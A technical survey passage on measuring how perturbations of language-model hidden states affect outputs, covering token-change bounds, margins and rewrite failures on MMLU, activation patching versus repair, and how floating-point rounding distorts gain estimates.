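Doubling the margin from 5 to 10 doubles the exact distance but multiplies the TCB by about 146. When one token has nearly all the probability, softmax is almost flat, and the TCB extrapolates linearly from that small slope. From (11, 1), a step of about 7.7 towards B is enough to change the probabilities by 1. Even with a smaller tolerance of $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the TCB is 110, while the real distance is 3.6.

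A tolerance of 1 is also a large change, since two probability vectors are at most √2 apart. Liu and colleagues say they care about relative values, not absolute ones, which is the only reasonable way to read their numbers.

### Results on prompts and generated text

The main experiments used one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The first moved the output vectors of the ten strongest competitors halfway towards the top token's vector, or the same distance away from it, while holding the hidden state and the probabilities fixed. As expected, the TCB rose in the first case and fell in the second for 90% of prompts. This confirms that the formula depends on the arrangement of the vectors as well as the probabilities, but it doesn't test how the model responds to perturbations.

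The experiments on prompts come closer to that. Liu and colleagues took exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and school maths problems from GSM8K, chose those the model answered badly or inconsistently, and rewrote the prompts to raise both accuracy and the TCB. They then tested the prompts with paraphrases, synonyms, reordered examples and distracting sentences. On the MMLU questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, and the worst accuracy under these changes rose from 15% to 30%. The average TCB rose from 1,983 to 2,734.

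Better prompts might be more robust whether or not anyone uses the TCB, so a second comparison is more useful. Choosing prompts that gave the right answer a high probability led to 70% accuracy and a worst case of 40%. Choosing them with the TCB led to 72% and 65%, a large gain in robustness at nearly the same accuracy. Choosing prompts by their margin might have worked as well, but Liu and colleagues didn't try it. The margin had risen from 1.5 to 4.0 on the rewritten MMLU prompts, a much larger proportional increase than the TCB's.

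They also varied the prompt for a single maths problem about a man who is paid for trimming branches. In one variation, they added the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Margin | TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples using algebra | 100% | 3.25 | 8.2 |
| The same examples, with the remark | 0% | 5.23 | 47 |
| The same examples, the remark and "You are a brilliant mathematician" | 0% | 5.98 | 62 |
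| A nearly identical worked example, the remark and an instruction to use algebra | 0% | 5.55 | 104 |
| The remark and the instruction, without examples | 0% | 11.29 | 49,450 |

The only prompt that worked had the lowest TCB, so a high TCB doesn't show that an answer is right. Across all eight versions of the prompt, TCB and the margin gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The last value is enormous, as we'd expect from the exponential growth in the toy model. A few near-certain answers like this one can dominate an average TCB, so averages over sets of questions need caution.

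To test the TCB on generated text, the researchers asked the model to write "banana" five times and then stop, and computed the TCB at every token. The TCB dipped sharply at around steps 5–10 and 20–25, and stayed high after about step 30, which they say can happen when a model is stuck in a loop. They note that averaging perplexity over the text would hide the dips. However, the dips often coincided with jumps in the probability of the second most likely token, which anyone with access to the logits can already see.

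### Flat distributions and top answers

Liu and colleagues compared the TCB with the effective vocabulary size,

$$V_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i o_i^2},$$

which is 2 for an even split between two tokens and 1,000 for a uniform guess over 1,000. On 309 diverse prompts, the correlation between the two was 0.95, while the TCB's correlation with the margin was −0.40. The radius was therefore largest, on the whole, when the model had the least idea what came next. On 360 prompts designed to produce confident answers, the correlation with effective vocabulary size fell to 0.08 and the one with the margin rose to 0.62.

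The first result follows from the squared probabilities. Suppose that $K$ tokens are equally likely and all their vectors are a distance $R$ from the average. Each token contributes $R^2/K^2$ to the squared norm, so

$$\|J\|_F^2 = K \cdot \frac{R^2}{K^2} = \frac{R^2}{K}, \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{K}}{R}.$$

The radius with 1,000 tokens is √500 (about 22) times as large as with two. Yet the leading tokens are tied in both cases, so the exact distance to a different top token is zero. The radius is larger for the uniform guess because a step of the same size moves less probability among its many tokens than between the two tokens in the even split.

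Liu and colleagues also compared 16 prefixes for the same continuation and found that the TCB rose as the prefix became less related in meaning to a target prefix (R² = 0.91). If relevant context made the state more stable, the TCB should have fallen. The result probably reflects the same effect, since unrelated prefixes may have left the model with flatter distributions.

*Unmask the State* (2026), which studies language models that fill in masked tokens, derives the smallest change in the probabilities, measured by KL divergence, that flips the top token. It proves that this change moves probability from the top token to the second most likely one until they are equal, and leaves all other tokens unchanged. If the two tokens have probabilities of 1% and 0.5%, the required divergence is only 0.00085. If they have 99% and 1%, it is 0.64. Keeping the divergence below 0.001 is therefore too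 loose a limit to prevent a flip in the first case, and far stricter than necessary in the second.

A radius within which the probabilities change little therefore can't substitute for one within which the top answer stays the same. Liu and colleagues describe the TCB partly as the distance at which the model's leading prediction changes, but the formula doesn't measure that distance. If a model always outputs its top token, the exact distance to a change in that token is the right quantity. If it samples from the probabilities, the TCB's criterion of a small change in probabilities is more relevant, though the straight-line estimate is still unreliable for confident predictions.

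### First-order influence

Both radii depend on the scale of the hidden state. The rescaling described for APEX therefore changes every distance at the rescaled layer, even though it leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure for image classifiers that avoids this dependence on scale. It uses information geometry, which defines distances between probability distributions.

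Their first-order influence measure, FI, compares two effects of the same tiny perturbation $v$. One is the change in some quantity of interest, such as $f = -\log P(\text{predicted class})$. The other is the change in the whole output distribution:

$$\mathrm{FI} = \max_v \frac{(\nabla f \cdot v)^2}{v^\top G v}, \qquad G = \sum_y P(y)\,\nabla \log P(y)\,\nabla \log P(y)^\top.$$

For a tiny step $v$, $v^\top G v$ is about twice the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. The maximum equals $\nabla f^\top G^{-1} \nabla f$ when $G$ has an inverse. But $G$ usually has no inverse, because the perturbation has more dimensions than there are classes, so Shu and Zhu first discard the directions that don't affect the output.

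FI stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the norm of the Jacobian by 255 but doesn't change FI. Rescaling hidden layers doesn't change it either. Researchers can therefore use FI to compare perturbations of a picture with perturbations of the weights, even though the two have no common unit.

The cost of this property is that FI has no notion of distance in the original space. In the two-answer toy model, every direction that changes the probabilities at all has the same FI, even if one direction has a thousand times the effect of another. More generally, if a perturbation can shift the class probabilities in every possible way, the formula reduces to

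$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. With a handful of possible answers, a whole picture or hidden state will usually have enough dimensions for this, and FI then contains no more information than the model's confidence. For perturbations with fewer effective directions, this value is the maximum.

Shu and Zhu tested FI on two image networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. To see whether it could find unusual pictures, they made 3,000 pictures of two overlapping handwritten digits and labelled each picture as one of its two digits. FI and the Jacobian norm had almost identical ROC curves, but FI had higher precision at a given recall, which matters more when outliers are rare. For these tests, they based $f$ on the given label, so FI would have been high wherever the network gave that label a low probability.

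Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, applied FI to language models and to models that also accept images. They usually restricted the classes to a few possible answers, such as A to D. With Qwen-VL, they masked the ten patches with the highest FI in each image, then compared the results with masking patches chosen by two older measures. Masking by FI gave the lowest accuracy in four of five categories. On questions about actions, accuracy fell from 81% to 32% with FI and to 66% with the Jacobian norm. But the masked patches may have contained information needed for the answer, so part of the drop could reflect missing evidence rather than instability.

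For one picture, the model gave its answer a probability of 72%, and masking the patches changed the answer. Dai and colleagues report FI values of up to 4.9 for this picture, but the formula gives at most 0.39 at that probability, so they must have scaled or computed the values differently.

Their test on text is closer to the hidden states of a language model. They attacked the first token's embedding in four Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and changed only the 0.1% of dimensions that each measure ranked as most sensitive. On four MMLU subjects, changing the dimensions ranked highest by FI gave the lowest accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. Many of the gaps were tiny, such as 27.0% against 27.3% on business questions for the largest model, and most scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

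## Why equal displacements can have different effects on the output

The exact distance to a tie at the final hidden state is measured in the worst direction, the one in which the smallest displacement produces a tie. An ordinary prompt edit rarely pushes the state in that direction, and it usually begins to alter hidden states many layers earlier. Two edits can therefore displace a hidden state equally far, yet only one may change the answer. The outcome depends on the margin before the edit, how much the later layers amplify or shrink the displacement, and the displacement's direction relative to the readout, the final step that turns a hidden state into scores.

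### The margin before the change

The margin is the easiest of these to measure, and it alone explains a lot. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on questions in French, before and after small edits. It sorted each model's correctly answered questions into four groups by the gap in probability between the two leading answers. In all six models, the group with the smallest gaps had the largest share of answers that became wrong.

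*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions about images, irrelevant text changed the margin $m_0$ to approximately $am_0 + b$, so answers flipped mainly when they had been close to a tie. For instance, if $a$ = 0.8 and $b$ = −0.4, a margin of 1 falls to 0.4 and the answer stays the same, while a margin of 0.3 falls to −0.16 and the answer flips.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared runs of the same model at different numerical precisions. The size of the hidden-layer displacement did not distinguish the tokens that changed from those that didn't, but the margins of the two groups differed by a factor of about 150. Differences in precision cause only tiny displacements, so the margin probably matters more in this case than when someone rewrites a question.

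### Predicting which rewrites fail

Hu and colleagues studied 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with six kinds of rewrite from a published benchmark. Some change the grammar, for example to "It was the judge who ...", and one adds a red herring. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in the original wording, and counted a failure when it answered a rewrite incorrectly. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%), and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

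They first tried a straight-line estimate halfway through Qwen. For each wrong answer $j$, they took the gradient $g_j$ of the correct answer's lead $m_j$ over it, and calculated how much of that lead the displacement $\delta$ should use up:

$$R = \max_j \frac{-g_j \cdot \delta}{m_j}.$$

An estimate above 1 predicts a flip, but the estimate almost never exceeded 1, even for rewrites that caused a failure. As a ranking, it had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original margin alone. The size of the displacement at this layer scored 0.462, slightly worse than chance. But combining the margin and the displacement with the gain from the middle of the network to near its end raised the AUROC to 0.907. The later layers had evidently changed the displacement in ways that the slope at the middle layer didn't predict.

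Hu and colleagues then looked for the part of the network where gain was most informative. Their final score is a logistic regression on three numbers: the original margin, the displacement at the start of a short stretch of layers, and the gain across those layers. The best stretch was layers 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen and 38 to 45 of 60 in Gemma.

| Predictor of failure | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
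| Original margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| Margin, displacement and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 |

They tested each regression on questions and kinds of rewrite it had not been fitted to. However, they had chosen the layers using the same data, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

Comparing rewrites of the same question shows that the margin doesn't fully explain which ones fail. In Qwen, 92 questions had both failed and successful rewrites, which gave 625 pairs of one failed and one successful rewrite with the same original margin. The failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. When the two measures were put on a common scale and added, the sum was larger for the failed rewrite in 81% of pairs.

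The score also helped find new rewrites that caused failures. Hu and colleagues generated 25,691 rewrites of 241 other questions and searched for those with high scores, without looking at Qwen's answers to them. Of the rewrites the search finally selected, 20.0% caused failures, compared with 2.5% of low-scoring controls. But on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, the margin alone predicted failures better than the score did, with an AUROC of 0.956 versus 0.926. Replacing gain with the displacement at the end of the stretch raised the score's AUROC to 0.978. Hu and colleagues made that change after seeing the first result, though, and the test had only 15 failures.

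Some of the failures may be reasonable answers to a changed question. An AI reviewer checked the MMLU rewrites of 100 questions and rejected every example of three of the six kinds of rewrite because they might have changed the task. The score ranked failures about equally well among the accepted rewrites, but these included only 19 failures.

### Changes along and across the displacement

Gain compares only the lengths of two displacements. To include direction, Hu and colleagues split the displacement at the end of the stretch, $\delta_b$, into a part along the incoming displacement $\delta_a$ and a part $r$ at right angles to it:

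$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r.$$

If $\rho$ is the length of $r$ divided by the length of $\delta_a$, the gain $G$ satisfies

$$G^2 = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2.$$

Suppose the incoming displacement is (2, 0) and the outgoing one is (1.2, 1.6). The part along the original direction is now 1.2 long, 60% of the original length, so $q$ = −0.4. The sideways part is 1.6 long, 80% of the original length, so $\rho$ = 0.8. Both displacements have length 2, so the gain is 1.

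Suppose the margin starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every unit of the second coordinate. The outgoing displacement then raises it to 2.6. If the sideways part had pointed the other way, the outgoing displacement would have been (1.2, −1.6), with the same $q$, $\rho$, length and gain, but the margin would have fallen to −0.6 and the answer would have flipped.

In Qwen, most of the extra growth in failed rewrites was sideways. Between layers 52 and 54, the squared gain was 0.44 higher for failed rewrites than for successful rewrites of the same question, and the sideways term $\rho^2$ accounted for 0.38 of that 0.44.

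To test whether the sideways direction affects the answer, Hu and colleagues swapped it between a failed and a successful rewrite of the same question. They edited the last token's state at layer 54, keeping $q$, $\rho$ and the gain the same to within rounding error. On 44 questions, the swap corrected 75% of the failures, while random directions matched for edit size corrected about 39%. Giving the successful rewrites the direction from the failed ones made 34% of them fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. Random directions probably corrected so many failures because they removed a harmful direction, even without supplying a helpful one. The same experiment on ReClor showed a similar pattern, but with only seven questions.

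A further experiment nudged the state along the gradient of the margin, by a tenth of the length of the displacement caused by a rewrite. This changed the margin by an average of 2.38, while nudges of the same length at right angles to the gradient changed it by an average of 0.01. Inserting the rewrite's full displacement at the same position changed the margin by an average of 0.90. The nudges were accurate enough to use in only 65 of 601 cases, so these averages don't all come from the same set of questions.

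Which direction is more harmful can also depend on which output we measure. The earlier comparison of rotations with changes of length, from *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, shows this in Pythia-410M, a small language model. Rotations of size 5 raised the loss on ordinary text by 3.76, while changes of length raised it by only 0.70. On a grammar test, changes of length did more harm, lowering accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotations lowered it only to 87.9%. A model passes this test by giving sentences like "The dogs run" a higher probability than ones like "The dogs runs", so it can pass even if it predicts text very badly. Some of the difference in loss comes from gain, since the rotations had grown more by the final layer. Models with a different kind of normalisation also showed a different pattern.

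### No single direction of failure

Hu and colleagues corrected failures in Qwen by moving the last token's state at layer 54 toward its state under the original wording of the same question. Replacing the state entirely corrected 81% of 187 failures, and moving it halfway corrected 51%. In a smaller set of 72 failures, random moves of the same length as the halfway step corrected only 3%.

Making the displacement smaller did not reliably restore the right answer. In an experiment on Gemma, researchers took directions that had restored the right answer on other questions and applied them at layer 38. They compared each direction with its mirror image, which had the same length and left the state equally far from its clean version. The mirror image reduced the displacement at layer 45 by more in 38 of 48 cases. Yet among failures, directions borrowed from other kinds of rewrite corrected only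 5 of 96 trials, and their mirror images corrected 3.

A test on Qwen's attention layers gave a similar result. Restoring the output that an attention layer had produced for the original wording reduced the displacement at layer 54 by about 10%, but had no clear average effect on the margin. Some rewrites raise the margin, and restoring the original output in those cases removes an improvement. Hu and colleagues then changed the rule to focus on failures and finalized it before testing 250 new questions. The new rule corrected 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random edits corrected none, but it still had no clear benefit across all rewrites.

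They also tested 538 rewrites with the answer options in four orders, using only questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order with the original wording. Only 32 of the rewrites caused a failure in any order. Of these, 28 did so in one order, three in two, and one in three. So even for a single rewrite, whether the displacement does harm depends on something as incidental as which letter stands for the right answer.

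Corrections computed for the current answer order fixed 16 of the 37 failures. Corrections taken from other questions with the same correct letter worked in 10 of 148 trials. In a separate test, inserting the clean attention output from the original order made Qwen choose the old letter in about a quarter of cases, though that edit was typically five times as large.

A running system lacks several of the inputs to the three-part score. A user sends one prompt, with no original wording to compare it with, so the system can't compute the displacement or the gain. Measuring the margin requires the correct answer, which the system doesn't know. Developers could fit the weights and choose the layers in advance, but they would need labelled failures. Adding the gradient at the original hidden state gave a perfect ranking on ReClor, which had 14 failures, but this also requires the original wording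 and the correct answer.

### Displacement, patching and repair by layer

It is tempting to assume that the layer with the largest displacement is the one responsible for a failure. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested this on GSM8K maths problems with typos, scanning errors, homophones and three other kinds of noise. They compared three measurements at each layer:

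- Sensitivity was the cosine distance between the clean and noisy states, averaged over tokens.
- Causal importance came from activation patching. They inserted the clean state at one layer of the noisy run, and counted how many failed answers became correct.
- Repair was the change in accuracy on noisy problems after training a small adapter, a set of extra weights, on a few neighbouring layers.

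To check the patching, they also inserted the clean states at all layers at once, and trusted the results only if this corrected at least 80% of failures. Of the five models in the main comparison, Phi-3.5 passed with 100% and Llama-3-8B with 90%. Across the layers of these two models, the rank correlations between sensitivity and causal importance were −0.88 and −0.72, respectively. Patching worked best in the early layers, but the displacements of failed and successful examples could be told apart mainly in the late layers.

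These correlations are less certain than they look, because neighbouring layers are so similar that each model provides only about three to five independent data points. The method may also favour early layers. A clean state inserted early feeds into all the later layers. When it is inserted late, the layers before it keep their noisy states, and tokens generated afterwards can still attend to those. Because displacement in Llama grows with depth, such a bias could produce a negative correlation on its own.

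The adapters gave the following changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 | −5.3 | not tested |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Patching did not find good places for adapters in either Llama or Phi-3.5. Labiosa and colleagues go further and conclude that the layers picked out by patching are the worst places for a repair. That fits Llama fairly well, but not Phi-3.5, where patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 and adapters did much less harm there than in the middle of the network. Patching supplies the exact clean state for each input, but an adapter has to learn one correction and apply it to every input, including clean ones, which changes what all the later layers receive.

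Displacement was also a poor predictor of how well different models kept their correct answers. With three other kinds of typo, Llama's final-layer displacement was more than four times that of Phi-3.5, but Llama kept 87–90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) measured divergence with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewrites that flipped the answer diverged from the original at earlier layers than rewrites that left it unchanged. Failures may therefore begin to affect the model's leading answer before they are noticeable in the overall size of the displacement.

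### When hidden states move and the answer doesn't

Wani and colleagues examined the opposite case, in which a model's answer stays the same while its hidden states move. Text overlays moved the states of Qwen3-VL-2B by an average of 78% of the typical distance between randomly paired, unrelated images. Shifting the picture moved them by only 4% of that distance, and rotating it by 30 degrees by 9%. Overlays moved the states almost nine times as far as rotation did, but changed only 1.6 times as many answers (19.2% against 12.2%).

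The relation between displacement and answer changes also differs between models. Gemma-3-4B changed 20% of its answers when shown overlays, about as many as Qwen, but its states moved only 18% of the distance between unrelated images.

These averages include images whose answers changed, so 78% isn't the average displacement of the images whose answers stayed the same. But the images with unchanged answers must have moved too. If they hadn't, the 19% whose answers changed would have had to move about four times the typical distance between unrelated images to produce the average.

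Wani and colleagues interpret this silent drift as hidden fragility. As evidence, they show example images in which increasing noise reduced the margin before the answer changed. In Qwen3-32B, larger displacements among rewrites of the same question were associated with more failures, which also fits this interpretation.

The states may instead move mostly in directions that don't affect the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of a random perturbation falls in such directions. This is a share of the squared length, so the part that affects the output still has 24–37% of the perturbation's length. The estimate is also for tiny random steps, so it may not hold for a text overlay, which is neither tiny nor random.

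*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) gives an example of a large displacement that had little effect on whether a model's programs worked. It added noise to the vectors that the model uses for reasoning before it writes a program. The average cosine similarity to the original vectors fell to 0.116, yet the share of programs that passed their tests fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. The text of the programs changed much more, with the share that exactly matched the original falling from 97% to 28%.

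A second perturbation could test whether silent drift, where a first perturbation moves the hidden state but leaves the answer unchanged, is an early sign of fragility or harmless. Researchers would compare cases of silent drift matched by their margins both before and after the first perturbation. Keeping that perturbation in place, they would add one of a different kind and count how many answers flip. Cases with larger displacements should flip more often if silent drift is an early sign of fragility, and at about the same rate as the others if it is harmless. Applying the second perturbation to the clean input instead would only show whether the question was fragile to begin with.

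In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) ran a related test on the outputs of 135 simple classifiers. It measured how strongly each classifier responded to a feature when the rest of the input was only partly revealed, in cases where the feature made almost no difference once the whole input was visible. These vanishing responses had a rank correlation of 0.974 with how often the feature changed the prediction in another context, compared with 0.588 for the overall size of the response. A response that barely affects the final output can therefore predict changes in another context, though some of the tasks were designed to produce this behaviour, and the test did not involve hidden states.

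The experiment with four answer orders comes closest to this test in a large language model. Most of the 32 harmful rewrites left the answer unchanged in three of the four orders, so a displacement that has no effect on the answer in one setting can cause a failure in another. But the other 506 rewrites caused no failure in any order. It remains to check whether the 32 caused larger displacements than the other 506 even in the orders where the answer did not change.

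## How rounding error and step size distort the measurements

Two clean runs on the same text can give different hidden states because computers store numbers with limited precision. Researchers usually attribute the whole displacement between a clean run and a perturbed one to the perturbation, but some of it may come from rounding error. If the displacement is no larger than the difference between two clean runs, it can't be used to measure the perturbation's effect, and dividing it by a tiny step produces an enormous gain that the network doesn't have.

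### Why two clean runs can differ

Language models mostly run in the number formats fp32, which uses 32 bits per number, and fp16 and bf16, which use 16. Just above 1, the gap between neighbouring numbers is about 0.00000012 in fp32, 0.00098 in fp16 and 0.0078 in bf16. Larger numbers have proportionally larger gaps. The bf16 format is coarser than fp16 because it uses three more bits for range. This lets it hold numbers about as large as fp32 can, while the largest number fp16 can hold is 65,504.

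Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next bf16 number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again.

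A transformer's layers consist largely of long sums, and a GPU may split these sums differently depending on the batch size, the number of inputs it processes together. The company Thinking Machines Lab, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), attributes most of the variation in models' answers to identical requests to this effect, because batch size changes with server load. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied models that receive their own output as their next input. With the shapes of all the matrices held fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit in all 448 cases.

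Hardware and batch size also affect results. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always selecting the model's most likely token. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation across these combinations of 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

### The size of the numerical floor

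*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how far hidden states move when only the batch size changes, using batches of 4, 8 and 16. The table gives the median relative displacement at the last token of the prompt.

| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| fp16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | invalid |
| bf16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.49% |

Rounding moves hidden states about an eighth as far in fp16 as in bf16, as expected from fp16's three extra bits of precision. Gemma's hidden states were too large for fp16, so most of its results in that format were NaN (not a number). In bf16, changing the batch size moved Gemma's states slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did (0.49% against 0.44%). Comparing a clean run with a perturbed run at a different batch size can therefore add as much error as comparing runs in different formats.

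These figures are numerical floors. If a typo moves a Llama state by 1% in bf16 and the two runs used different batch sizes, the difference in batch size alone could explain the movement. Rounding error distorts larger displacements proportionally less. It usually points in a direction unrelated to the real displacement, so the measured displacement is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other two sides are the real displacement and the rounding error. A real displacement equal to the floor is measured as about 41% too large, but one ten times the floor is measured as only 0.5% too large.

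Khatri also tested whether this movement changes the decisions of probes, which are small classifiers that read a hidden state. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise spam messages or the sentiment of film reviews under one configuration, then ran them under others. At the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size or format altered only 0.076% of decisions. In fp32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 decisions, including those on generated text.

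In bf16, using a different batch size changed the model's first generated token for 2.1% of texts but only 0.14% of the probes' decisions at the same position. Khatri attributes this difference to the model's two leading tokens often being nearly tied. By the 20th generated token, the outputs at the two batch sizes had diverged in about a quarter of the texts.

Across all changes of batch size and format, 2.8% of probe decisions at the 20th token differed between runs. The rate was 0.15% where the generated tokens matched and 12.9% where they didn't, so most of the differences came from the probe reading different text. Average accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because most of the differences cancelled out. Spam and sentiment are fairly easy to recognise, though, and a probe with smaller margins would probably change its decisions more often.

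### The staircase

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied far smaller changes. They moved the input embeddings $x$ by a distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ of length 1, and computed the gain at the final hidden state:

$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x)\|}{\epsilon}.$$

In exact arithmetic, the ratio of the output change to the step size $\epsilon$ approaches $\|Jv\|$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. One paper calls this limit the directional condition number. It can't exceed the Jacobian's largest singular value.

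With a step of 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, directions with larger singular values had larger gains, as expected. With a step of $10^{-10}$, this pattern disappeared. Even directions with singular values close to zero appeared to have very large gains, and the paper reports gains above a million. The largest singular value for the prompt "The capital of France is" was only 615.

A gain of a million with a step of $10^{-10}$ means the final state moved by only $10^{-4}$. If the real gain is at most 615, the step can cause a movement of only about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so more than 99.9% of the displacement is rounding error.

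Islam and colleagues then increased $\epsilon$ in very small steps and compared each final state with the one before. Most steps changed nothing, and a few caused sudden jumps, so a graph of the total change looks like a staircase. The flat parts occur because most embedding values are too large for such small steps to change them. Near 0.01, neighbouring fp32 numbers are about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ apart. Spreading a step of $10^{-10}$ evenly over 4,096 coordinates adds only about $1.6 \times 10^{-12}$ to each, roughly 1/300 of the change needed to round to the next number. Only coordinates very close to zero, where the gaps are smaller, can change. When one does, many later sums may round differently, and the final state jumps.

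Suppose a sweep has 1,000 steps of $10^{-12}$, and the final state moves by 0.0001 in ten of them and doesn't change in the other 990. Each jump then has an apparent gain of 0.0001 divided by $10^{-12}$, or 100 million. The mean over the sweep is a million and the median is zero, and neither estimates the network's real gain. Using steps a tenth as long over the same range would raise the apparent gain at each jump to a billion, but the mean would stay at a million because the same ten jumps would be averaged over ten times as many steps.

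The measured values have the same pattern. The median was zero for both models and both sets of prompts, while the means were as follows:

| Model | Prompts | Mean apparent gain | Largest drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests | 3.8 million | 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General questions | 8.8 million | 0.015 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful requests | 680,000 | 0.0003 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General questions | 260,000 | 0.0003 |

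Except for Llama on general questions, the lowest margin during the sweep equalled the average margin to four decimal places, so these jumps hardly affected the output. They matter more when two tokens have almost equal scores. Islam and colleagues constructed an embedding where this was the case and tested a grid of points within $10^{-8}$ of it in each of two directions. About 16% of neighbouring pairs of points had different leading tokens.

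They describe three ranges of step size: a constant one in which nothing changes, a "chaotic" one dominated by rounding, and one in which the real response dominates. For one prompt, they measured the largest step that left the final state unchanged in every bit. It averaged $9 \times 10^{-11}$ and varied little across all 4,096 singular directions, even though the singular values ran from 615 to almost zero. The ranges moved to larger steps in bf16 and smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic, which is good evidence that they come from the number format. (The plateaus that models learn in training are a separate effect, at far larger step sizes.)

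Averaging can remove some of the error. Along the most sensitive direction, where the correct gain was 615, a single estimate was above 900. Islam and colleagues added random shifts of about $10^{-9}$ to both inputs, averaged the final states over ten runs and got about 600. But the random error in an average usually falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 runs. A step ten times as long gives the same reduction without extra runs, provided the network still responds linearly at that distance.

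### Does rounding error grow through the layers?

Islam and colleagues describe an "avalanche" in the early layers, where a tiny change either disappears or grows enormously. Khatri found growth of about 1% per block and no exponential amplification. In the deeper blocks, the relative displacement was typically 1.6 times that in block 3.

These results are compatible because the two papers divide by different quantities. Islam and colleagues divide the final displacement by the original step. Khatri divides the relative displacement in a later block by the one in an earlier block, and rounding has already affected both displacements.

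For example, a relative change of $10^{-12}$ can make a few sums in the first layers round differently, which raises the difference to $10^{-7}$. If the remaining layers raise it to $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, the gain from the original step is 160,000, although the difference grows only 1.6-fold after the first layers. Khatri's measurements begin at block 3, so they can't rule out rapid growth in earlier blocks, where Islam and colleagues place the avalanche.

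Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, gives a formula that explains why the final error needn't shrink with the step. Ignoring much smaller terms, the relative error in the final state is at most

$$u \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{M_l}{\|X_L\|} \prod_{k=l+1}^{L}(1+\rho_k),$$

where $u$ is the relative precision of the format, $M_l$ describes how much rounding error layer $l$ can add, $X_L$ is the final state, and $\rho_k$ is the largest gain of the function that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Every layer adds an error of its own, and later layers can amplify it. In GPT-2, a score based on this formula had an average correlation of 0.37 with the actual error. Leaving out the later layers' gains reduced this to 0.21. Amplification therefore helps to predict the error, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

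A tiny step may not be safe to use even when a clean run repeats perfectly, because the perturbation changes the numbers that the computer has to round. Khatri's floor for Llama in fp32 was zero because the sums happened to run in the same order at every batch size. Yet Islam and colleagues found rounding jumps in an instruction-tuned version of the same model, also in fp32.

Rounding differences can also grow over repeated passes through a model. Jones ran feedback loops in 64-bit arithmetic and changed only the batch layout between runs. The runs drifted apart for 190 of 192 loops classified as chaotic and stayed together for 182 of 192 periodic loops.

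### Choosing the step size

Jones gives a simple way to recognise a false growth rate. In terms of gain, the measured value is roughly the larger of

$$\text{the real gain} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\epsilon},$$

where $\sigma$ is the relative rounding noise in each run and $\epsilon$ is the relative size of the step. If we make the step ten times smaller, a real gain stays about the same and a false one rises tenfold.

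In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) perturbed embeddings in a small reasoning model running in fp16. Over a range of perturbation sizes, the displacement in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the perturbation, so the gain was steady. With smaller perturbations, the displacement stayed near 0.0005, which matches the gap between adjacent fp16 numbers from 0.5 to 1.

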